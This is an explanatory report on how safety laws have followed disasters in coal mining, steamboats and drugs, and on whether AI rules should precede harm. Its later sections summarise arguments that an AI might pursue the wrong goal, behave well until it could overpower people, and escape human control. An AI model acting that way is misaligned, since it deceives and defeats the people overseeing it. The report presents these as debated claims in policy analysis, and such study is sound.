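# Safety Regulation After Disasters: The Historical Record and What It Means for AI

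## What it means to say that safety rules follow disasters

Safety regulation is the law that governments use to limit the harm that industries and technologies do to workers, users and bystanders. An industry's safety regime consists of the laws, regulator, inspections and penalties that govern it. Many of the best-known regimes took their present shape after an accident that killed many people, and people often treat this sequence as normal. In current debates over how to govern artificial intelligence, some people cite this history as reassurance and others as a warning.

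Coal mining in the United States is the clearest example. Michael Punke, in Origins' *Written With the Blood of Miners*, reports a common saying among miners that safety laws "are written with the blood of miners". An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 men and boys on December 6, 1907, and Congress set up the Bureau of Mines in 1910. In November 1968 an explosion and fire at Farmington killed 78 miners. President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on December 30, 1969, according to *Mining Disasters*, a history by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Explosions at the Scotia mine in Letcher County, Kentucky, killed 26 people in March 1976, and the Mine Act followed in 1977. On January 2, 2006, an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia led to 12 deaths, and accidents at two other mines killed seven more people by late May (MSHA,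 2015). President Bush signed the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act, or MINER Act, on June 15.

The series stopped after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia on April 5, 2010, killed 29 miners, the most in any American coal mining accident since 1970. House Democrats backed a bill that would have made it easier to shut down dangerous mines, raised penalties and protected whistleblowers. The Huffington Post (2010) reported that the bill took eight months to reach the floor and came up under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. It won a majority of 214 to 193 but fell 58 votes short of two-thirds, with one Republican for it and 27 Democrats against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 616*. Two years later the National Mining Association still opposed the bill and House Republicans were holding it up, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Its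 sponsors were preparing to introduce it again on the fifteenth anniversary of the explosion, according to *Kaine and Scott to Introduce Bill to Protect Miners’ Safety* (2025), from Senator Tim Kaine's office, and Congress has passed no comparable law.

### Three claims in one saying

The miners' saying combines three claims: that there were no rules before the disaster, that the disaster determined when a law passed, and that it determined what the law contained. A single case can support one of these claims and refute another.

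The claim that no rules existed before the disaster is the least accurate. It is roughly true of Monongah, since the only earlier federal statute, from 1891, covered mines only in the US territories. By the time of Farmington it was false. MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* lists a right of entry for federal inspectors in 1941, unenforceable safety standards in 1947 that lapsed after a year, and an act in 1952 that made standards mandatory in underground coal mines and let inspectors order miners out of imminent danger. Congress extended the 1952 act to small underground mines in 1966. These rules were weak, which calls for a different explanation than an absence of rules would. Under the 1952 act, which Congress passed after an explosion killed 119 miners at West Frankfort, Illinois, an operator who broke a safety standard faced no fine. President Truman signed the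 act reluctantly and denounced its shortcomings, according to the West Virginia encyclopedia e-WV.

There is better evidence that disasters set the timing of safety rules. In the autumn of 1968, before the Farmington explosion, the Johnson administration sent Congress a bill to strengthen federal enforcement, but too late for Congress to act on it. The explosion brought what MSHA calls "new converts to the cause", the Nixon administration expanded the proposal, and it became law thirteen months after the deaths. Congress might have passed some version of the bill without the explosion. The MINER Act is harder to explain without a disaster. It was the first major amendment to federal mine safety law since 1977 (Rappaport 2006, *Coal Mine Safety*, Congressional Research Service), and it came less than six months after the Sago disaster.

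The record is mixed on whether a rule's content responds to the disaster before it. Parts of the 1969 act respond directly to an explosion, such as the end of exemptions for mines classed as "non-gassy". But the act also set health standards and paid benefits to miners disabled by black lung, a disease caused by years of breathing dust rather than by explosions. MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969* calls Farmington a flashpoint that came after years of deaths and growing awareness of the disease.

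The MINER Act follows its disaster more closely. Twelve men at Sago survived the blast and barricaded themselves in. Four of their breathing devices failed, and the others held about an hour of oxygen. Rescuers took 42 hours to arrive, and by then eleven of the twelve had died of carbon monoxide poisoning. The act required more oxygen, better rescue teams, two-way communication with the surface and stronger seals on abandoned areas. The accident prompted lawmakers to require more oxygen, but regulators already knew of that fix. According to Punke's essay in Origins, they had drafted a rule to increase miners' emergency supplies, and the Bush administration dropped it on taking office in 2001.

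### How a disaster becomes a law

The standard account of this process comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described three "streams" that flow through government more or less independently. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026) summarizes them. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they ought to deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group pressure and the public mood. The streams usually do not meet. When they do, they open a policy window, a short period in which a law can pass because attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

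A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream. Kingdon called an event that does this a focusing event but defined the term loosely, and Thomas Birkland later made it more precise. In Birkland's definition, as given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm is concentrated in one place or one community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get or whether it will lead to anything.

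Farmington fits the model well. The explosion supplied the problem, the Johnson bill was a finished proposal, and the new administration was willing to take it up. Upper Big Branch was also a shocking event, and a bill was written, but it lacked the political support to pass. The number of deaths does not explain the difference, since Congress passed a law within six months of Sago, which killed 12 people, but passed none after Upper Big Branch, which killed 29. One possible reason is that Congress had legislated only four years before Upper Big Branch, which made it easier to argue that the law was adequate and the operator was at fault.

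*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) found similar contrasts in other fields. According to the publisher's summary, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, while the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects were less tangible and whose politics were already polarised, had less concrete results. Much depends on conditions before the event, such as whether organised groups are ready to mobilise, and on how clear the event's causes and harms are. DeLeo and colleagues add that one-off events tend not to open windows for policy change, which more often open after repeated experience of the same problem.

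The definition also shows that harms that are neither sudden nor rare, such as black lung, are likely to go without a law. Miners did win federal protection against black lung in 1969, but in a law that an explosion helped to pass. In August 2026 federal researchers found the disease in 32 percent of veteran underground coal miners in Central Appalachia, and rates are the highest since 1978. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), an advocacy report, describes how the federal government has failed to enforce, and moved to roll back, a 2024 rule on the silica dust that makes the disease worse.

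Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, discuss the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and elected officials respond with rules. Their triggering events include works of journalism, such as Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, and slow epidemics, such as the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused in the late 1950s.

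They present the narrative as an alternative to capture theory, whose classic statement is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operated mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce, and firms want to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. They usually succeed because each firm has a lot at stake, while each voter has little reason to learn about the issue. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

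Stigler's theory claims too much as a general account of regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that industries often oppose costly rules and lose, and that Stigler's own data on truck weights and occupational licences also fit the view that regulation serves the public. American mine owners did not acquire the 1969 act for their own benefit. Still, the theory explains parts of the mining record that the tragedy narrative leaves out. According to e-WV, lobbying by coal operators seriously weakened each attempt at meaningful protection, and the Bureau of Mines became an agency devoted to production. Public anger can force a law onto the agenda, but it fades, and the industry is still lobbying when Congress settles the details.

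### Four types of case, and the reform lag

Because the saying covers several different claims, comparing industries requires a finer classification. A safety law can stand in one of four relations to a disaster:

- A disaster created the regime. No binding rules of the relevant kind existed, and none were close to adoption.
- A disaster released a measure already pending. The American drug law of 1938 is an example, since Congress had been considering such legislation for years before a poisonous medicine forced the issue, as Leo Ryan explains for the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy.
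- A disaster strengthened an existing regime.
- Rules came first. Lawmakers adopted an anticipatory rule, meaning a binding safety rule that predates the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent.

Some laws fit two descriptions. The 1969 act strengthened an existing regime, but it was also a pending bill before the disaster. This report classifies such laws as pending bills, because that history shows most clearly how much the disaster contributed.

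The reform lag is the time from the triggering event until the resulting rule takes effect. The following example applies both measures to coal mining.

| Disaster | Deaths | Federal law | Reform lag | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monongah, 1907 | 362 | Bureau of Mines, 1910 | 2 years 7 months | Created the regime, in part |
| West Frankfort, 1951 | 119 | Federal Coal Mine Safety Act, 1952 | Passed the following year | Strengthened an existing regime |
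| Farmington, 1968 | 78 | Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, 1969 | 16 months | Released a pending measure |
| Scotia, 1976 | 26 | Mine Act, 1977 | 2 years | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Sago, 2006 | 12 | MINER Act, 2006 | 5½ months to signature | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Upper Big Branch, 2010 | 29 | None | None | No reform |

Monongah only partly counts as a case of rules following a disaster, because the Bureau of Mines could do research and investigate accidents but could not inspect mines. Federal inspectors did not gain a right of entry until 1941, so on a stricter reading the disaster led to an agency, and regulation came decades later.

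The lag also depends on which disaster it is measured from. The Mine Act took effect on March 9, 1978, two years to the day after the first Scotia explosion. But the act also brought metal miners under the same law as coal miners, and Mining Monthly connects that change with a fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho, which killed 91 people in May 1972. The lag from that fire is nearly six years.

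A law can follow a disaster without saving lives. MSHA credits the 1969 act with steady declines in deaths, from 260 coal miners in 1970 to 16 in 2014. But *Coal Mine Safety and Health* (Levine, 2010) reports that deaths in coal mine accidents fell almost continually from 1925 to 2005, so the decline began more than four decades before the act. *Dead Laws for Dead Men* (Curran, 1993), a historical study, concludes that federal legislation did little to change conditions in the mines.

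### Counting the disasters that changed nothing

Every law in the table followed a disaster, but this is weaker evidence for the saying than it appears because of how people compile such lists. They start with a famous law and look back for an accident that came before it, and in a dangerous industry they will usually find one. If large accidents occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in the T years before any given date is 1 − e^(−λT). For a search that goes back two years, that chance is about 63 percent if there is one accident every two years on average, and 86 percent if there is one a year. A law that Congress passed for unrelated reasons would therefore, more often than not, follow a disaster that seemed to explain it. In the decade before 1910, more than 2,000 people a year died in American coal mines. Between Monongah and the creation of the Bureau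 of Mines, an explosion at Marianna, Pennsylvania, killed 154 people, and someone compiling a list could name it as the trigger almost as plausibly.

The share of laws that follow disasters is also different from the share of disasters that lead to laws. Someone who wants to predict what will happen after the next accident needs the second figure, which cannot be calculated from a list of laws. They would need a list of disasters, compiled regardless of what followed, that includes Upper Big Branch as well as Farmington. They would also need to search for laws that no disaster preceded.

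Little research has tested the link between crisis and regulation. Carpenter and Sin complained that the link was so widely believed that it remained "virtually unexamined". Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) quote that complaint in *Recalibrating risk*, at the end of a volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They studied how rules change after a crisis, and they acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often this happens, since they mostly chose crises that were followed by regulatory change. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant reform. Their example of a reform without a crisis is the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which Congress created as part of the Clean Air Act.

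People who apply this history to AI draw three conclusions from it. Some think lawmakers should base rules on experience of actual harm, because rules written earlier rest on guesses about dangers that may never appear. Others think the first AI disaster may be too large for anyone to learn from, so binding rules have to come before it. A third group expects smaller AI accidents to come first and cause enough alarm to bring in rules before a catastrophe.

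## The case for letting experience of harm shape the rules

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky is the best-known defender of the idea that safety rules should mostly wait for demonstrated harm. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that it usually does better to learn from its errors and recover from them.

Wildavsky had argued, in the article *No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All*, that trying to eliminate risk is futile and counterproductive. He defended that view in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at Three Mile Island (Wildavsky, 1979). He attacked what he took to be the demand of nuclear power's critics, that nothing be tried without a guarantee against error. Anyone who has to know how a thing will turn out before doing it, he wrote, can do nothing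 new, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

The book presents this as a choice between two strategies, anticipation and resilience. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book, quotes its definitions. Anticipation means trying "to predict and prevent potential dangers before damage is done", and resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". A law that keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe is an example of anticipation. An industry's ability to develop a new drug quickly when a new disease appears is a form of resilience.

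In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky argue against relying on anticipation, partly because it requires people to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. Regulators seldom know all of this about a new technology. Far more dangers might appear than ever do, so most precautions guard against harms that would never have happened, and they use up money and attention that people will need for the dangers nobody foresaw.

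Precaution can also directly reduce safety, because the same technology often both endangers and protects people. Walter Olson gives examples in *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of the book in Reason. When regulators ban the sweetener cyclamate, people consume more saccharin. When they block nuclear power, utilities burn more coal, and when needless precautions raise air fares, more people drive. A regulator who looks only at the product under review misses the risks of whatever replaces it.

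Wildavsky's third claim is that wealth protects people against dangers that no one has identified. An earthquake in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. He often cited the lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. A rule that makes society poorer therefore leads to deaths, even if nobody can identify the victims.

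The link between wealth and safety is the weakest part of the argument. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the Cato Journal, agreed that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that each further gain in income makes them safer. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, added that some of the improvement in health came from anticipation, as governments monitored disease and looked for hazards.

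According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can both predict a danger and know what to do about it, and wanted more resilience where either kind of knowledge was missing. In the 1979 letter, he conceded that relying only on resilience would overload society's ability to respond, and proposed guarding against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe can agree and still want rules now. But Wildavsky rejected one argument for such rules, that officials should add a further margin to a risk assessment "to be conservative." He argued that a proper assessment already weighs how bad an outcome would be by how probable it is, so an official who adds the margin counts the same fear twice.

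### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). More study cannot fully solve the problem because, as the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into their economic and social lives.

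Governments can regulate a technology early, when they know little about its effects, or late, when it is harder to control. Those who want rules to follow harm accept the difficulty of acting late. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), published by Technology Liberation Front, Adam Thierer argues that people who call for early control rarely say exactly what the law should require. He expects societies to "muddle through" and adapt to new technologies, as they have before.

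Collingridge instead proposed keeping technologies easy to correct. Genus and Stirling describe his tests: how long it takes to discover a mistake, how much the remedy costs, and whether alternatives remain available. Nuclear power did badly because of its large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. In his letter, Wildavsky reached a similar conclusion about energy, that a country should not depend on any single source. By this reasoning, waiting for evidence is reasonable only while a technology can still be changed. AI gives a mixed result. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it in an afternoon, but it cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

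### The argument applied to AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), come closest to Wildavsky. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend), and recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk. They argue that drastic measures that assume an uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse. According to a summary by Downes, who disagrees with him, Kapoor also objects that "extraordinary" interventions restrict people over harms that are only anticipated, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

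This position is supported by Narayanan's forecast, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", which would give institutions time to learn from one accident before the next. AI systems have become far more capable since the essay appeared. This doesn't refute the forecast, which is about how fast societies change, but it does leave a smaller margin for error.

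Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue against laws that address today's harms. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

Others would try existing law first even for present harms. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, points out that laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination apply whatever tool the wrongdoer uses. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm would leave the following to courts and existing agencies:

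- injuries and losses from defective AI products or careless use of them
- discrimination in hiring, housing and lending
- price-fixing by algorithm
- deepfakes and cloned voices that criminals use for fraud or identity theft
- false claims by companies about their use of AI

He argues that thousands of judges deciding real disputes case by case will learn more than a legislature drafting one statute in a period of alarm. He accepts rules made before any injury, provided lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the problem.

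Wildavsky would have doubted part of this. He approved of the older law of personal injury, under which a victim had to show fault and a court fitted the remedy to the harm. By 1988, he thought, American courts had moved so far towards strict liability, which makes a producer pay without proof of fault, that lawsuits worked like regulation. According to Short's account of the chapter, companies kept products off the market, doctors ordered unnecessary tests, and small towns could not afford insurance. Chisholm counts on product-liability claims to make AI developers careful. If courts interpret those claims broadly, the threat of lawsuits could discourage experimentation as effectively as a licensing law.

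President Trump's administration has also said it opposes robust regulation of AI. That position is narrower than those of Wildavsky and Chisholm, who both expect the rules to change when experience exposes a real gap.

### Red flags and steamboats

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey 2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, gives the history that best suits this side of the debate. In 1865 the British Parliament required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Members of Parliament were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons. The same rules applied to the light motor cars that inventors built in the 1880s and 1890s, and Parliament did not repeal the flag requirement until 1896. Some commentators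 blame the delay for Britain's loss of its early lead in car making.

The example is not clear-cut. Parliament had heard of fatal accidents before it acted, so the law was not pure guesswork. It still counts as a case of rules coming first under this report's classification, because there had been no disaster of the kind that usually leads to a safety regime. Railway companies and the horse-carriage trade had also lobbied for strict limits, so Stigler's theory that industries use regulation to keep out rivals explains the act at least as well as excessive foresight does.

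Lindsey finds the same fault in S.B. 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess the risks of their largest models and to be able to shut them down fully. It covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. One projection put the cost of a training run of that size at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. At the later price, the bill would not have covered a model as large as those it was written for. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold.

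This shows how quickly an early rule can go out of date, but better drafting could have prevented much of the problem. An earlier version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the operations threshold, but legislators dropped that clause under political pressure.

Lindsey criticises the 1906 federal food and drug law because officials had to prove harm after a product was on sale. For AI, the article recommends an expert central regulator that regularly reviews its rules. Companies would have to demonstrate safety before harm occurs. This approach would leave less to the courts than Chisholm's would, and Lindsey agrees only partly with Wildavsky.

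The article's account of American steamboats is a better test of learning from harm, because Congress did learn from steamboat disasters. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed a steamboat safety act that July. The act called for "suitable" lifeboats without saying how many, and local judges chose the inspectors. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Congress passed a stricter act 33 days later, with detailed boiler standards and licences for pilots and engineers, but left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

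According to Lindsey, the *Moselle* disaster created the regime and later disasters strengthened it. Congress passed the first act about ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded, but the first national inspection service came almost 33 years after the explosion. Wildavsky was right that a rule against all error would have stopped the steam engine, and these laws did improve as Congress learned what was wrong with them. But the faults of the 1838 act could have been found without more explosions. Anyone reading it could see that it did not say how many lifeboats a ship needed.

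### What has to be true for the case to work

Learning from harm requires, first, that early accidents be small enough to survive. Wildavsky wrote of sampling the unknown "in small doses", and nobody can apply the lesson after an irrecoverable loss. He argues that a society stays safe because its parts take risks separately, and some of them fail. Short stresses that this works only if the failures are independent. If a system and its two backups each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million if their failures are independent, but one time in a hundred if a single flaw brings down all three. When thousands of organisations rely on the same AI model, they are no longer taking risks separately in the way Wildavsky's argument requires.

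People also have to be able to trace the harm to its cause. This was easy in the Air Canada case, because a chatbot had stated a policy that did not exist. It was much harder with black lung, because the dust did its damage over years. Short notes that personal injury law has not effectively deterred companies from causing injuries that stay hidden for a long time. An AI system that slightly worsens many decisions could do a great deal of harm without any of the people harmed knowing they had a reason to sue.

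Finally, companies and governments have to act on what they learn soon enough to matter. Short thought Wildavsky was too quick to assume they would, because firms, unions and governments all have short-term reasons to cut corners or conceal information. The steamboat and mining records support Short. Mining regulators, for example, had drafted a rule for more emergency oxygen years before the Sago explosion.

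### Who pays for the lesson

Even if all of this is true, some people are hurt so that others can learn. Wildavsky wrote that "pioneers pay the costs of premature development", which is fair enough for an inventor. But the passengers on the *Sultana*, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, had not chosen to take that risk. Short objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and pays little attention to who gets which. He argues that a vague promise of benefits will not reassure people who are harmed by the errors of others.

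Supporters of this approach reply that caution also harms people. Chisholm writes that a regulator faces hearings and headlines if it approves a drug that kills someone, but no scandal if it delays a drug that would have saved someone, because nobody can identify the patient. He applies this argument to AI that could detect tumours early or speed up drug discovery. Wildavsky added that the poor suffer most when safety rules raise prices.

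Deaths from delay count as much as deaths from accidents, and political systems tend to overlook them. But Chisholm describes a bias in how regulators behave and does not estimate how many deaths delay has caused or would cause in AI. The reply is also much stronger for a medical system than for a product that mainly saves its users time, so it cannot justify the same permissive rule for every use of AI.

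Compensation would answer part of the fairness objection. Katzman was surprised that Wildavsky attacked the tort system, since spreading losses is one of the main ways a society recovers from accidents. He thought the system may make people more willing to accept risky technologies, even if its verdicts are arbitrary. Insurance also spreads losses that would ruin a single person or firm. Both depend on someone being able to pay, so a victim can collect no more than the assets and insurance of whoever caused the harm.

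## The case that AI's first disaster may be too large to learn from

Compensation and insurance work only if people are left after a disaster to pay, to collect and to change the rules. Some writers on AI fear that its first disaster could leave nobody in that position. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A society can learn from a disaster only if enough people survive it, with enough control over events, to change course.
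2. AI could do harm from which humanity cannot recover.
3. That harm could come first, or so soon after the first warning that nobody has time to respond.
4. So rules to prevent it must be in force before it happens.

Few people dispute the first premise. Wildavsky accepted it when he wrote about sampling the unknown in small doses. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that rules written in advance would reduce the danger enough to outweigh their drawbacks.

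### Errors that nobody can correct

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its modern form in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He argued that nobody can manage such a risk by trial and error, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". Both world wars, AIDS and the Chernobyl accident fall short of his definition. People developed their habits for dealing with danger through survivable disasters like these, and Bostrom doubted that the same habits would work for larger ones. One of his examples was a superintelligent machine whose makers give it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

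Early nuclear weapons scientists made a serious error that they could learn from, but a mistake in an earlier calculation might have left no one to learn from it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new thermonuclear bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the scientists survived to correct the mistake. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom remarks that it was lucky they got the second calculation wrong and not the first.

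Toby Ord makes the same argument in *The Precipice* (2020), writing that existential risks "require foresight rather than trial and error". He counts among these risks extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a world locked into a bad form of government "with no way back". The last matters for AI because it makes the second premise easier to satisfy. If a government or an AI system took permanent control, billions of people might survive and still be unable to change course.

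### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot uninvent it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret or removed all the glass from the world, and civilisation would have been ruined even if only a tiny fraction of people were willing to destroy a city. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

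The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
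- States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

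A black ball can cause destruction even if no one wants it. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of 1945 had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. He lists AI among the technologies that could put states in a similar position, each with a strong reason to take a risk that all would be better off avoiding.

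The paper also considers the alternative of waiting until a particular danger becomes clear and then acting. Bostrom answers that countries need years to negotiate an agreement and build the means to enforce it, while the interval between a clear warning and the deadline could be short or "even negative". During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. This is good evidence that governments can fail to act on a danger they all recognise, but weaker evidence that the time available will be short, since the same governments had decades and have so far avoided a nuclear war.

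### Why AI might give little warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason specific to AI for expecting the worst harm early. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down in time. If it understood its situation, it would have reason to behave well until it could win. Any smaller disaster would therefore come from a less capable system, and people could blame it on the criminal who misused that system or on a fault that a smarter model would not have.

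Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers could learn from an accident even if everyone survived it. When a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a developer whose model misbehaves cannot do this kind of analysis and instead retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. If so, the first premise needs strengthening, because survivors also have to understand what went wrong.

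This account is weakest on the period between harmless systems and unbeatable ones, when an AI might be capable enough to attempt something terrible and still fail in public. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such attempts to improve so gradually that each seems like old news, but they are predicting how people will react, which nobody can deduce from the technology.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the third premise in terms of time. Nathan Gardels quotes him in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, a 2026 article in Noema. Russell expects a point after which AI systems achieve their objectives regardless of what people want. An earlier point, harder to notice, comes when the time left before that loss of control is shorter than the time needed to learn how to prevent it. He says most people he talks to believe this earlier point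 has already passed. He is reporting opinion in his field, and he does not estimate either length of time.

Russell does not think the companies can solve the problem themselves. In Fortune (2026), he said that each leading chief executive wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take over the market and investors would remove the executive. According to NDTV, one of these executives told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

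### Approval before release

Russell wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they deploy it, as builders and aircraft makers must. According to a summary of his remarks on the site Stellar Moments, the standard would depend on the harm. A chatbot that impersonated a person once a month might be acceptable, but for human extinction he suggests a limit of perhaps one chance in 100 million a year, or about one in a million over a century. He expects companies to object that they do not know how to meet any numerical limit on risk, and replies that nobody would accept this from the nuclear industry. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers cannot analyse their models' failures, no company could show that it met the limit, and his requirement would amount to a ban. A guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI calls for an outright ban on developing superintelligence.

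*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American law could accommodate an approval system for AI. A regulator could control three steps: training a model, publishing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and letting customers use it over the internet. The proposal borrows certification from aviation, staged review from medicines, and mandatory accident-prevention features from nuclear power. The paper concludes that courts would probably uphold approval rules, but that Congress would have to pass a new law first. It also concludes that the normal procedures for making regulations may be too slow for AI. To have these rules in place before a first disaster, Congress would therefore have to act without a disaster to prompt it.

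Politicians on both sides of California's S.B. 1047 agreed that AI regulation should not wait for a disaster. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told TechCrunch, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 2024 that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of where people used them, and because he thought rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

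Those two demands are hard to satisfy together when the harm has never happened. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) answered that evidence includes prediction, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. Prediction does count, but physicists could calculate that harm from a well-tested theory, and there is no such theory for a loss of control over AI. The same report found that some experts thought large-scale harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

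### An illustration with the Pareto distribution

A simple model illustrates what the third premise depends on, though none of its numbers are estimates for AI. Suppose the number of deaths per accident follows a Pareto distribution, in which small accidents are common and very large ones are rare but possible. The chance that an accident kills more than x people is then (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest death toll counted and a larger exponent a makes large accidents rarer.

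Let r be the number of deaths that forces reform, and c the number beyond which society cannot recover. The first accident of size r or more will also be of size c or more with probability

(m/c)^a ÷ (m/r)^a = (r/c)^a.

If r is 100 deaths and c is 1 billion, then c is 10 million times r, or seven orders of magnitude larger. One billion deaths is close to Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's people.

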